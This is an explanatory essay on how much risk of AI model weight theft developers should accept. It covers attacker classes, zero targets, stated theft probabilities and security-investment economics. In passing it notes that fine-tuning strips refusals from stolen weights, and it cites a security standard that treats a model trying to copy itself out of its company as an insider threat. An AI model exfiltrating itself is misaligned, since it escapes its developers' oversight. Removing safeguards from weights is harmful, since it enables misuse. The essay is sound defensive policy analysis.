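# How Much Risk of Model Weight Theft to Accept: Zero Targets, Tolerated Rates and Their Limits

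## What can be stolen and what a tolerated rate measures

Model weight security is the part of computer security that tries to stop people from copying AI models without permission. A model's weights are the numbers it acquires in training, often trillions of them, which together determine how it turns an input into an output. They are stored in ordinary files. Anyone who obtains the files can run the model, alter it and pass it on, and the company that trained it cannot recall the copy. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google keep the weights of their strongest models secret and sell access to the models over the internet. Other developers, such as Moonshot AI in China, publish their weights for anyone to download.

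No security programme can guarantee that a secret file will stay secret forever. Companies, governments and researchers can therefore either state how much loss they accept or aim for none. The choice depends on what counts as a loss, who the thieves are, and what unit the loss could be measured in.

### Why a copy is enough

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the US research organisation RAND, concentrated on the weights because they are the product of everything expensive about a model: the computing power, the training data and the improvements in method. GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million to train, and Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), by the Washington think tank CNAS, put frontier training runs at hundreds of millions of dollars. A thief avoids that cost and, according to RAND, needs only two other things: computing power to run the model, and its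 architecture, the layout that tells a computer how the weights fit together. RAND thought that a thief might infer the architecture from the weights, and estimated the running cost at under half a cent per thousand tokens (the word fragments that models process).

Moonshot's release of its Kimi K3 model in July 2026 is a more recent example of how quickly others can put a model's weights to use. When the software developer Willison (2026) noted the release in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, seven providers were already selling access to the model through a single routing service, most at $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. Those providers had Moonshot's approval and documentation, which a thief would lack, so the comparison somewhat overstates how quickly a thief could do the same.

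A thief who copies a model's weights can run the model outside the developer's control. A company that sells access uses software to screen requests, block some and log the rest, but that software stays on the company's machines. NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, observed that people who run a model on their own computers are harder to monitor than people who reach it through a website or a programming interface. Developers also train models to refuse some requests, such as requests for help with a weapon. These refusals are built into the weights, so they are copied with the file. But in the interview *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Nevo, who led the RAND study, said that whoever holds the weights can remove the refusals by fine-tuning, a short round of extra training on chosen examples.

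Two years of further research have done little to change this. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), safeguards remain much easier to remove when users have the model's weights. Some researchers have tried to build refusals so deep that removing them would cost about as much as retraining the model. Others have broken the best of these with as few as ten unrelated training examples, according to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), and techniques for making a model "unlearn" dangerous knowledge have tended to hide it instead. This evidence comes from models that developers chose to publish, but it also applies to theft, because a thief with a copy can do whatever a downloader can. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that attackers may use an open model to look for weaknesses in similar closed ones. A stolen copy would presumably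 serve that purpose even better, since it would be identical to the closed model.

### The size of the file

Companies that keep their weights secret seldom publish the size of their models, so open models near the frontier are the best public guide. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters (individual learned numbers), according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). A model of that size takes up 5.6 terabytes at 16 bits per number. Models are commonly shrunk to four bits per number, with some loss of accuracy, which would reduce that to 1.4 terabytes. The download of Kimi K3, which has the same number of parameters, was 1.56 terabytes, according to Willison.

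A 1.56-terabyte file takes about three and a half hours to copy over a fast office connection of one gigabit per second, and 144 days over a link a thousand times slower. RAND considered this size an advantage for the defender, since a company has a fair chance of noticing or blocking so large a transfer, and expected the advantage to grow as models grew. That has happened only in part. RAND cited an estimate that GPT-4's weights already ran to terabytes in 2023, but three years later a model with 2.8 trillion parameters still fits in less than two terabytes, because developers store each number in fewer bits. The file also fits on one portable drive, so its size hinders theft over a network far more than theft by someone who can carry a drive out of the building.

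Design knowledge lacks the bulk of model weights. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) found that the techniques and know-how that go into building models are harder for companies to protect than weights. A company can keep its weights on a few servers, forbid copies on laptops, and let most staff use the model through an interface that doesn't give them the file. But a training technique exists in code, documents, chat messages and the memories of the people who devised it. Participants in the researchers' workshop remarked that the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, is compact enough to leak in an overheard phone call.

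A thief can use stolen model weights at once. Using a stolen technique takes computing power and engineers, but a thief who has them can apply it to one model after another. The two kinds of theft overlap somewhat, because the weights can reveal part of the method that produced them.

### Theft, distillation and account misuse

Full theft means that an unauthorised party obtains a usable copy of the weights. Public debate often confuses it with distillation, in which a developer sends a model large numbers of questions and trains a rival model on the answers. Distillation requires no access to the weights. CNAS reports that, by Anthropic's count, the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax together generated more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, and that one network ran over 20,000 fraudulent accounts in parallel. The copier can gain a lot, but only gradually. It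 still has to train its own model, and the targeted company can close the accounts and change its defences during the campaign.

Misuse of a legitimate account is different from weight theft. A customer may try to get a model to help with a cyberattack, but the model stays on the company's servers, where the company can read the traffic and cut off the customer's access.

RAND drew the boundary a little differently. It listed distillation among the ways of attacking weights, because mimicry can reproduce what the weights do, and left the misuse of legitimate access out of its scope. There is good reason to exclude both from a tolerated rate. Both happen through a service that the company has chosen to sell, so a company could secure its weights perfectly and still lose a great deal through distillation. The remedies are to screen customers and limit what they can buy.

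### Who the thieves are

A company has to specify who the attacker is before it can estimate how likely a theft is. RAND defined a scale of five "operational capacity" classes for this, OC1 to OC5, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues adopted unchanged. Each class describes an operation by its people, time, money and starting position.

| Class | People and time | Budget | Starting position | Typical operations |
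|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited security skills, several days | Up to $1,000 | No infrastructure, no access | Hobbyist hackers; mass attacks aimed at nobody in particular |
| OC2 | One broadly capable person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Own attack tools, no access | Individual professional hackers |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure, no access; or an insider with access and few resources | Well-known criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
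| OC4 | 100 people from several professions, a year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state help, such as legal cover | Leading state-sponsored groups, many foreign intelligence agencies |
| OC5 | 1,000 experts, years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades | The few top priorities of the most capable states |

Even OC1 attackers, at the bottom of the scale, are worth taking seriously. RAND mentions a USB cable, on sale for $180, that gives an attacker full remote control of the device it plugs into, and an OC1 budget would buy five of them. OC3 includes both criminal syndicates and senior researchers with a grudge, because RAND judged that guarding against either takes a comparable investment, although the measures differ.

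Nevo's example of the skill of state-sponsored groups was the SolarWinds intrusion, which began in 2019 and is attributed by investigators to a group working for Russia's foreign intelligence service. The intruders hid a backdoor in routine software updates that 18,000 organisations installed. They then chose more than 200 of these organisations to exploit, including Microsoft and the Pentagon, and by later estimates went unnoticed for about 14 months. The most capable states can each run more than 100 OC4-level operations a year.

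*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft from a task force of AI companies, data-centre operators and former officials, gives the fullest description of OC5. It describes the equivalent of 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of anything public, working for years with up to $1 billion and a state's infrastructure. Its main case is a company close to automating AI research, since a model that can speed up the building of its successors would justify such an effort by a rival state. It also counts a model that tries to copy itself out of the company as an insider threat.

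The classes describe operations, so the same intelligence agency may mount an OC4 operation against one company and reserve its OC5 operations for another. For each class, RAND defined a matching security level, from SL1 to SL5, that should probably stop operations of that class.

### Residual risk, tolerance, target and limit

Residual risk is the risk that remains once all the chosen defences are in place, whether or not anyone records it. In the interview with Rodriguez and Harris, Nevo said that security can be improved but not made perfect, since each added defence raises the resources an attacker needs and so reduces the number of attackers who can succeed.

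A tolerance is how much of that remaining loss a programme accepts without treating it as a failure. A target is the level the programme works towards, which may be far below the tolerance. A hard limit is a level the programme commits never to exceed, with a response fixed in advance if it does, such as taking servers offline. One company can have all three: it might aim for no intrusions anywhere, tolerate ten a year on its office network, and set a hard limit of zero on the machines that store the weights.

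"Zero" can mean any of them. A manager who announces a policy of zero theft may mean a target, in which case a break-in calls for repairs and another attempt to meet the target. If the manager means a hard limit, the same break-in may call for shutting the service down.

### Three quantities that a rate can measure

A tolerated rate is a tolerance with a period attached, and the loss it counts may be any of three different quantities.

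**Theft probability** is the chance that a specified class of attacker achieves full theft within a specified period. RAND's experts scored how feasible each method of attack was for each class, but RAND warned that a score describes a single operation, and that the chance of at least one success is higher if many attackers try. If the attempts are independent, with a chance *p* of success per attempt and *n* attempts a year, the yearly probability is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. For example, twenty attempts at 1% each give about 18%.

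Nevo applied the same formula to insiders. If 50 employees can read the weights and the company is 98% sure of each, the chance that all 50 stay honest is 0.98 to the power of 50, or about 36%, so the chance of a leak is almost two-thirds. The calculation works well as a warning against wide access, but it is incomplete as a rate. The 2% doubt has no stated period, such as one year or a whole career, and the formula treats the employees as independent when a single recruiter might approach several of them.

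**Leakage rate** is the amount of protected information that can leave a system per unit of time, in bits per second. Dividing a file's size by the rate gives the shortest time a thief would need to steal it by that route. A company that sells answers must let some data leave its servers, so the rate cannot be zero while the service runs. Some designs cap it in hardware. A rate that is safe for weights does not protect design knowledge. At 100 kilobits per second, a 1.56-terabyte file takes about four years to leave, while a page of text describing a new training method takes a quarter of a second.

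**Access events** are occasions when an unauthorised person or program reaches a protected system without obtaining the weights. Their practical advantage is that a company can count them, but it can count only those it detects. For 14 months, a SolarWinds victim's count would have left out the most serious intruder on its network.

An invented company, Larkfield, shows how far the three can diverge. It keeps a 1.56-terabyte weight file in one data hall, and the network links out of the hall together carry at most 100 kilobits per second, so it does very well on leakage rate. However, twelve technicians, whom nobody searches, replace failed drives in the hall and take the old ones, unencrypted, to a recycler. If each technician has a 0.5% chance per year of selling a copy, Larkfield's probability of theft by insiders alone is nearly 6% per year and about 26% over five years. Halving the network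 cap would double the time needed to copy the file over the network but would not change the probability of insider theft.

Larkfield also recorded 40 access events last year, mostly logins to a document server with stolen passwords. None of the intruders came near the hall. Suppose the company now encrypts the drives, searches the technicians and installs better monitoring. Its theft probability falls sharply, but its count of access events may rise to 70 because it sees intrusions that it used to miss. A board that watched only that count would wrongly conclude that security had got worse.

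The question is whether a company that holds frontier weights should state how much theft, leakage or unauthorised access it tolerates, and if so, in which of these quantities. People outside the company bear part of the damage from a theft, so the answer concerns more than the firm and its insurers. Some people hold that zero is the only defensible aim, because a theft cannot be undone. Others want companies to state an accepted annual probability of theft for each class of attacker, so that outsiders can check and dispute it. A third group, closest to RAND's own practice, would set the level of protection by the attacker it should stop and attach no number. A fourth group accepts small leaks as a consequence of running a service, provided that a hard block guards against theft of the whole file.

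## The case for aiming at zero

In autumn 2026 Ro Khanna, who represents Silicon Valley in Congress and is the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, wrote to the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI. He asked for data on every known attempt by China or another hostile party to access their model weights, and a description of their defences. According to Alper's Reuters article, *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, Khanna warned that a hostile non-state group that stole an advanced model's weights could endanger all of humanity, and that China could wipe out the American lead in AI with one click by stealing them.

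Two Republican senators, Chuck Grassley and Jim Banks, had sent similar letters to nine companies in April. They compared losing weights to having a finished product stolen rather than a blueprint, according to the Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Senator Banks Raises Concerns Over Chinese Espionage Targeting U.S. Artificial Intelligence Sector* (2026). They asked each company whether it could "robustly secure" its weights against Chinese attackers and, if not, what it would need.

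None of these politicians proposed an acceptable rate of theft, and Khanna's warnings are hard to reconcile with one. The reasoning behind that attitude has four premises, which differ considerably in how strongly they support a target of zero.

### The four premises

The most important premise in the case for zero is that nobody can take back a stolen copy. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), a proposal for how rival states should handle powerful AI, makes a comparison with a recipe for a biological weapon, which is "irreversibly proliferated" once public and can be used by anyone indefinitely. RAND had already counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its day "irreversibly leaked": a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in early 2024. Both leaked through people the developers had given access to, which is why the *International AI Safety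 Report 2026* could still state that no theft of weights had been publicly confirmed by December 2025.

A thief may keep a stolen model permanently, but the harm may not be permanent, since newer models may overtake it. In the 2024 essay *Lock Down the Labs*, from *Situational Awareness*, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner conceded that stealing GPT-4 would do little for China. He feared the theft of a model able to automate AI research, just as its developer was about to use it that way. The thief could start the same process at once, and a lead of a year or two, which would leave time for safety work, would shrink to a month or two or to nothing. On this reasoning, the demand for zero applies to a few models at a particular stage, not to every file a company owns.

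The next premise is that an attacker needs to succeed only once. Miles Brundage's *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* lists this among attackers' advantages, along with their many possible ways in and their enormous resources. The risk of theft accumulates over the years, just as it does over repeated attempts. Even a 2% annual chance comes to about 18% over ten years, if the years are independent. The ten-year figure is the relevant one because nobody can reverse the loss.

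However, an attacker who needs only one successful operation still has to get past every layer of defence in that operation. Small chances accumulate, but that doesn't mean the yearly chance must be large, and Brundage himself was fairly optimistic on that point. Weights are bulky, and few people need direct access to them. He pointed out that the organisations at the root of internet encryption routinely protect private keys that would be worth billions to a thief and that billions of people rely on every day.

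The third premise concerns external harm, meaning harm to people outside the company that was robbed. Brundage noted that the public might never learn of a theft, in which case national security could suffer without any consequence for the company. Aschenbrenner described security as a commons problem, in which a measure that slows research by 10% may put one company at a disadvantage to its competitors, even if the country would be better off if every company adopted it.

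Suppose, with invented figures, that a theft would cost Larkfield, the company with the single data hall, $3 billion and everyone else $40 billion. A new safeguard would cost $100 million a year and lower the yearly chance of theft by one percentage point. Larkfield would decline it because its own expected saving is only $30 million a year, although the expected saving for everyone together is $430 million. If Larkfield chose its own tolerated rate, it would therefore choose one far too high for the public. However, this is an argument about who should set the rate. A regulator that counted the full $43 billion would demand much stricter security than Larkfield would, but it would also stop short of zero once the next safeguard cost more than it saved.

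The last premise is that a published allowance weakens effort and tells attackers what the company will accept. The best evidence comes from Anthropic, whose published policy names the attackers that its current security standard does not cover. According to a 2025 summary by AI Lab Watch, a blog that follows companies' safety commitments, the policy excluded state programmes that specifically target Anthropic, about ten other groups with comparable means, and insiders who can request access to the systems that process weights. Anthropic's version history records that the policy previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". AI Lab Watch presumed that the company widened the exclusion because it could not otherwise have met its standard on time. It objected that excluding many insiders also excludes many outsiders, since an outsider can often hack an insider.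 The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, complained more generally that the requirements "got changed somewhat when inconvenient".

An aim of zero has no such figure or exception to adjust. But AI Lab Watch could criticise the change only because Anthropic had published its exclusions. The claim about attackers is weaker still, and has the least evidence of the four premises. A foreign intelligence service learns far more from probing a network than from reading a policy, and it would hardly give up because a company had announced a goal of zero.

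### Three senses of "zero"

People who call for zero may be predicting it, requiring it or choosing it as a direction for their efforts. Much of the disagreement over zero comes from confusing these meanings.

Hardly anyone predicts that no theft will happen. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), which argues against a race to build superintelligence, points out that even the Manhattan Project leaked key information to the Soviet Union. Aschenbrenner, one of the most alarmed writers on the subject, passed on a security expert's estimate that China could probably still steal the weights of a human-level AI after an all-out private effort to protect them, if the theft were its top priority. The expert thought that only something close to a government project could reduce the chance of theft to a single-digit percentage.

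As a requirement, zero is a hard limit: a company may not train or keep a dangerous model unless it can rule out theft.

Aiming at zero as a direction means continuing to reduce risk however low it gets. A company that tolerates a 1% chance of theft per year may stop improving its security once it reaches that rate, while a company that aims at zero would keep looking for the next safeguard it can afford.

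Most advocates of aiming at zero ask for progress toward it. AI Lab Watch judged companies' plans against "perfect security", but it asked them to build the ability to switch quickly to SL5, RAND's highest security level. *Implications of the AI Security Gap*, an essay by an AI safety researcher, noted that RAND defined even that level as enough to thwart "most" top-priority operations by the most capable attackers.

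### Vision Zero on Swedish roads

The best-known policy of aiming at zero is Vision Zero, which the Swedish parliament adopted in October 1997. Its long-term goal is that nobody should die or suffer serious injury on the country's roads. Road planners had usually weighed deaths against travel time and building costs, but the policy's designers held that no gain in mobility could justify a death. Road users must still follow the rules, but the policy made the people who design and run the roads responsible for keeping road users' inevitable mistakes from being fatal. Engineers therefore designed roads around the force a human body can survive. This led to limits of 30 km/h where cars mix with pedestrians, and to cable barriers down the middle of many rural roads to prevent head-on collisions.

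Alongside the goal, Sweden set interim targets. The first was no more than 270 deaths in 2007, about half the number in 1996. Sweden missed it, with 471 deaths in 2007, down from 541 in 1997. The next was no more than 220 deaths in 2020. Sweden recorded 221 deaths in 2019 and 204 in 2020, when the pandemic reduced traffic. The government then set out to halve deaths again by 2030.

It is hard to say how much of this the goal of zero achieved. Britain set percentage reductions in those years rather than a national goal of zero, and its road deaths fell 51%, from 3,599 in 1997 to 1,752 in 2019, compared with 59% in Sweden. Los Angeles adopted Vision Zero in 2015 and promised to end traffic deaths by 2025, but its yearly toll rose from under 200 to more than 300, so adopting the name alone evidently does little. Sweden's results came from barriers, speed limits and repeated targets, and the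 goal of zero may have helped mainly by giving officials a reason to keep setting new targets.

The Swedish example is also relevant to the fear that publishing a number weakens effort. The ceiling of 220 deaths was a kind of tolerated rate, but it had an end date, and everyone knew that a lower ceiling would follow. A company could likewise give its stated probability of theft an end date and then replace it with a lower one.

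Weight theft provides less feedback than road deaths do. Hundreds of people die on Swedish roads every year, so officials can see within a few years whether a new kind of barrier works. A company may go a decade without a theft, or suffer one and never notice. It would have to set interim targets for something it can count more often, such as the number of people who can read the weights. Grassley and Banks asked the companies for that number and how it had changed over time.

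### "Never events" in medicine

Medicine has tried something closer to a requirement of zero for some errors. In 2001 Ken Kizer, then head of the National Quality Forum, a US standards body, introduced the term "never event" for errors that should never happen, such as surgery on the wrong part of the body or an instrument left inside a patient. The Forum published a list of 27 such events in 2002. In October 2008 Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, stopped paying hospitals the extra cost of treating certain avoidable complications, some of which were on the Forum's list.

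The penalty seems to have changed little. Lee and colleagues compared infection rates in 398 hospitals or health systems before and after the new rule, and reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2012 that the rule had no measurable effect on the two kinds of catheter infection that Medicare no longer covered. The National Health Service in England adopted its own list of never events in 2009 and let its purchasing bodies fine hospitals for them. It dropped the fines in 2018 because they reinforced a culture of blame. English hospitals still report several hundred never events a year.

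The English list also shows when a rule of zero makes sense. An event belongs on the list only if a strong barrier would prevent it whenever staff used that barrier. In 2021 England's healthcare safety investigators found that several events on the list had no such barrier, and recommended removing them.

A similar test would give different answers for different routes to weight theft. Encryption would almost completely prevent theft from Larkfield's discarded drives, so such a theft could fairly count as a never event. But no known barrier reliably stops an OC5 operation, and RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 was not yet achievable. A company that listed OC5 theft as a never event would be promising something it could not guarantee.

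### The objection that nobody can comply

Critics of a zero target argue that when people cannot meet a requirement, they either ignore it or stop the work. There is evidence that both happen.

AI Lab Watch found that the companies' published plans reached only SL3 or SL4, and attributed this to competition, because SL5 would slow down any company that adopted it alone. Anthropic's experience is more telling because its policy once committed it to pause development if it could not put the required safeguards in place in time. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Anthropic explains that it had always expected some of the later safeguards to be difficult or impossible to achieve alone. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the new version dropped the commitment to pause and turned SL4 into a recommendation for the whole industry, though it lowered none of the protections already in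 place.

*Implications of the AI Security Gap* describes how strict security would hinder researchers. Experiments would wait for approvals. Staff could not take large amounts of data out of the secure network, in case the data revealed something about the weights, and could discuss ideas with fewer colleagues. Safety research might suffer most, because much of it requires wide access to the strongest models. *Superintelligence Strategy* adds that a double-digit percentage of researchers at most US AI companies are Chinese nationals, and that removing them would drive talent abroad. It concludes that security against a superpower is implausible, and recommends that companies defend against well-resourced terrorists and ideologically motivated insiders instead.

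This objection seriously weakens the case for requiring zero thefts, but it matters much less if zero is a direction to work in, because nobody can fail at that in a single night. Aschenbrenner warned against fatalism, arguing that American security only has to stay ahead of the effort China actually makes, which in 2024 was well below its maximum. *Implications of the AI Security Gap* argues that partial security reduces the number of parties able to steal a model, and that the states still able to would themselves want to keep it from terrorists. It also accepts the burden on research as "a minimal price to pay" for anyone developing technology that might cause extreme harm.

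Brundage proposed a narrower goal that would cost less. He thought companies could not afford to prevent every leak of a product plan or training technique, but could afford very strong protection for the weights of the most capable models, particularly if governments helped pay for the research. This narrower zero target also restricts researchers much less, since most of them can work with a model without ever having a copy of its weights.

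A company that improves its security every month may still be about to train a model that it cannot yet protect from a foreign state. Aiming at zero means it should keep improving, but doesn't determine whether it should train the model now or wait. That depends on how much risk is too much in the meantime.

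## The case for stating an accepted probability of theft

Every company that holds the weights of a frontier model already accepts some chance that they will be stolen, because it could eliminate that chance only by deleting the weights or never training the model. Managers decide how much risk to accept when they approve a security budget or reject a safeguard as too slow or too expensive, even if nobody mentions a probability. People who want companies to state an accepted probability of theft argue that, since companies cannot avoid accepting some risk, they should say how much.

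Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) made the argument for AI risks in general in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*. They wrote that companies "necessarily accept some level of risk" when they train or release a model. A company might, for example, accept a 0.01% increase in the chance that somebody obtains a biological weapon with the model's help. To choose such a figure openly, a company has to decide how much a life is worth and how cautious to be when the evidence is poor. These questions are hard, but companies already answer them implicitly every time they release a model.

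### What an unstated level costs

The invented company Larkfield shows how managers can accept a probability of theft by default. Its twelve unsearched technicians gave it a nearly 6% chance of insider theft each year. Suppose that searching them would have cut the chance to 1% and cost $2 million a year, but the managers refused because the staff would resent it. A theft would cost Larkfield $3 billion, so the managers saved $2 million a year but accepted about $145 million a year in extra expected losses. They never had to put this tradeoff in writing, and none of them would have signed it if they had.

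A stated figure would have given the security team something to object to. It would also have let them compare the searches with other ways of spending the same money, by ranking every safeguard by how much it lowered the probability of theft. Koessler and colleagues see a similar benefit across different kinds of risk, because a company that measures them all in the same units can avoid spending heavily on one while neglecting a larger one. They concede that the estimates would allow this even without a limit. A limit adds an obligation to act when an estimate exceeds it. Because the company sets the limit beforehand, it cannot wait for the estimate and then decide that the result is acceptable.

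Stating an accepted probability of theft gives outsiders a fixed point to check against. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) argue that a company without a stated tolerance defines acceptable risk through its choice of safeguards, which makes the level hard for anyone else to examine and any weakening hard to see. When Anthropic revised its exclusions, for example, critics could see that the company had removed more insiders from the scope of its security standard, but they couldn't tell whether this had raised the accepted chance of theft by a tenth of a percentage point or by ten points.

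Stating an accepted probability also guards against assessing only marginal risk, the risk a model adds to some baseline, which may be a competitor's model. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes this practice as increasingly common among developers. If all of them do this, total risk can climb without any single company recording an increase. For instance, a company could argue that its weak security matters little because thieves could steal an equally good model elsewhere, and its rivals could say the same about it. An accepted probability of 2% a year is absolute, so a competitor's poor security gives a company no reason to raise it.

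### "State-proof" as a number

The most explicit figure for theft by a state comes from an online discussion of what AI companies should do once AI greatly speeds up AI research. One participant called for "state-proof" security. When another objected that no such thing exists, the first defined it as an 80 to 90% chance that a top-priority Chinese effort to steal the weights would fail over two years. The participant thought this roughly matched RAND's SL5.

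A 10% to 20% chance of theft over two years looks less like full protection when expressed as a yearly rate. If the chance is the same in both years, the yearly probability is about 5% to 11%, because the chance of getting through one year safely is the square root of the chance of getting through two. This is the chance of success *if* China makes such an effort. If there were a one-in-three chance of such an effort in any year, the overall yearly probability would be about 2% to 4%. A company that publishes a figure has to say whether it assumes an attempt or includes the chance that none is made.

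The objector replied that companies would never adopt the isolation that RAND's measures call for, and that nobody could achieve 80% protection for two years against one of the Chinese state's top three priorities except by not creating the target. The second claim rested partly on a misunderstanding. The objector had in mind priorities on the scale of the state's own survival, while the first participant meant the three cyberattacks that China cared about most in a given year, which is close to RAND's OC5 class. After they cleared this up, the objector still thought it unreasonable to expect a company to protect a file in use against such an effort for two years.

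The two still disagreed, but now about the same claim, because it specified an attacker, a period and a probability. The security expert whom Aschenbrenner quoted gave a single-digit percentage but no period. Nine per cent over ten years is less than 1% a year, so a single-digit percentage could describe very different levels of security.

### What companies have published

Stelling and colleagues, writing for the AI risk organisation SaferAI, checked whether developers state anything comparable. They assessed twelve companies' safety frameworks, the documents that describe how developers will manage catastrophic risks, against 65 weighted criteria. They scored each criterion from 0%, for no mention, to 100%. Anthropic had the highest overall score, at 34%, and the median was 18%.

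One criterion comes close to requiring an accepted probability of theft. For every dangerous capability a model might reach, the company must set a quantitative threshold for its security, strict enough to keep the remaining risk within its tolerance. Ten of the twelve companies scored 0%. Google DeepMind scored 50% because it had tied its capability thresholds for misuse to RAND's security levels. RAND describes the attackers in numbers but says only that a system at a given level can "likely" stop them, and the assessors wanted a probability instead. Anthropic scored 10% for an estimate that its security standard would require 5–10% of employees to work on security. That figure measures effort, so a company could meet it and still be easy to steal from.

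The companies scored higher on the criterion that required only a description in words. G42, an Emirati company, scored 90%, although SaferAI had helped it write its framework. Google DeepMind and Meta scored 75%, and OpenAI scored 10%.

On the broader question of how much harm they would accept, all twelve companies scored 0% for stating a tolerance that combined severity with probability. Some had stated a severity. xAI named more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from certain kinds of attack, and OpenAI defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Neither said how likely such harm would have to be before the company stopped.

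These scores describe published commitments, so a company with a careful but unpublished estimate would still score 0%. Some companies may withhold their estimates for legal reasons. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, and Stelling and colleagues note that the law leaves unclear what counts as a violation. A company that publishes vague wording therefore runs less legal risk than one that publishes a figure. Stelling and colleagues see the risk of publishing a figure as part of the frameworks' purpose, which is to hold companies to account.

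### From accepted harm to accepted theft

One way to set an accepted probability of theft is to start with harm, as Koessler and colleagues propose. They distinguish a risk threshold, which limits the likelihood and severity of harm, from a capability threshold, which is something a model can do that calls for stronger safeguards. Most companies use capability thresholds because they can test a model's abilities far more reliably than they can estimate the damage it will do. However, a capability threshold chosen without a risk threshold may correspond to almost any level of risk. Koessler and colleagues would therefore have a company or regulator set the risk threshold first, trace the routes by which a model could cause that much harm, and then work out which capabilities and safeguards would keep the risk below the threshold.

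*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos et al., 2025), on which Stelling and colleagues based their criteria, treats the accepted risk as a budget that a developer can divide among different dangers. It links the accepted risk, the model's capability and the strength of the safeguards, so that fixing any two determines the third. In its hypothetical example, a model that scores 60% on Cybench, a test of hacking skill, must have RAND's SL3 protection to keep the yearly risk of $500 million in damage below 1%. A developer that could not provide the required protection would have to pause development.

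The same reasoning can produce a limit on theft. Suppose that Larkfield accepts a 1% yearly chance of contributing to a disaster on that scale, and reserves half of this budget for disasters caused with a stolen copy. If one theft in ten would lead to such a disaster, Larkfield can accept a 5% yearly probability of theft, because a tenth of 5% is 0.5%. If its next model is more capable and half of all thefts would lead to disaster, the accepted probability of theft falls to 1%, even though Larkfield still accepts the same risk of disaster. A company that kept the same limit on theft for every model would accept a growing risk of disaster as its models became more capable.

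The harm may come years after the theft. Koessler and colleagues suggest that a 12-month period would fit companies' business cycle, but note that it would miss a biological weapon that took several years to develop. A limit on theft should therefore count all the harm a stolen copy might later cause against the year of the theft.

Few of these proposals have become practice. Ziosi and colleagues found in 2026 that developers still mostly used capability thresholds instead of estimates of likelihood and severity, although several groups had proposed quantitative risk tiers or detailed scenarios to link those thresholds to such estimates.

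### How much security is worth buying

A risk budget still leaves open why the limit should be 1% and not 3%. Economists have a standard way to approach this, the Gordon-Loeb model, which Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb of the University of Maryland published in 2002. Gordon and Loeb, in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, asked how much a firm should spend to protect a set of information. Their model needs three ingredients:

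- *v*, the probability of a breach if the firm spends nothing more on security;
- *L*, the loss if a breach happens;
- *S*(*z*), the probability of a breach after the firm spends an extra amount *z*.

The expected loss without further spending is *vL*. Spending *z* reduces it to *S*(*z*)*L*, so the net benefit is *vL* − *S*(*z*)*L* − *z*. Each extra dollar lowers the probability by less than the one before, so the firm should keep spending until the next dollar would reduce the expected loss by only one dollar. Some probability of a breach remains at that point, and the firm should accept it.

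Gordon and Loeb's best-known result is that, for two broad families of curves *S*, the best amount to spend never exceeds *vL*/*e* (where *e* is about 2.718), or about 37% of the expected loss. For example, suppose each extra dollar removes a constant fraction *k* of the remaining risk, so that *S*(*z*) = *v*·*e*^(−*kz*). The best spending is then ln(*kvL*)/*k*. As a share of the expected loss, this is ln(*x*)/*x*, where *x* = *kvL*, which peaks at 1/*e* when *x* = *e*. According to *Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016), a later explanation of the model, the mathematicians Marc Lelarge and Yuliy Baryshnikov extended the result to many other curves.

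Now suppose Larkfield has trained a stronger model. With its present defences there is a 20% chance that somebody steals the weights this year, and spending a further *z* dollars lowers that chance to *v*/(*az* + 1), where *v* is 0.2 and *a* is 0.00000001 per dollar. The first $100 million halves the probability to 10%, but the next $100 million lowers it only to 6.7%, and the next to 5%. The best amount to spend is (√(*avL*) − 1)/*a*, which leaves a probability of √(*v*/(*aL*)).

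If a theft would cost Larkfield $5 billion in lost sales and lost lead, *avL* is 10, the best spending is $216 million, and the remaining probability of theft is 6.3%. If the harm to everybody, Larkfield included, would be $100 billion, *avL* is 200, the best spending is $1.3 billion, and the remaining probability is 1.4%.

| Loss counted | Best extra spending | Spending as a share of expected loss | Accepted yearly probability of theft |
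|---|---|---|---|
| $5 billion (Larkfield's own) | $216 million | 22% | 6.3% |
| $50 billion | $900 million | 9% | 2.0% |
| $100 billion (everybody's) | $1.3 billion | 7% | 1.4% |
| $200 billion | $1.9 billion | 5% | 1.0% |

Even the lowest accepted probability in the table is well above zero. To reach 0.1%, Larkfield would have to spend almost $20 billion, although going from 1.4% to 0.1% would reduce the expected harm by only about $1.3 billion. But if the loss is high enough, this method leads to much the same policy as a target of zero. If a theft would do $10 trillion of harm, the optimal spending rises to $14 billion and the accepted probability falls to about 0.14%.

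An auditor can also run the calculation backwards. If Larkfield's engineers agree on the curve and the company spends $216 million, it is acting as if a theft would do $5 billion of harm in total. The auditor can then ask the board whether it believes that figure.

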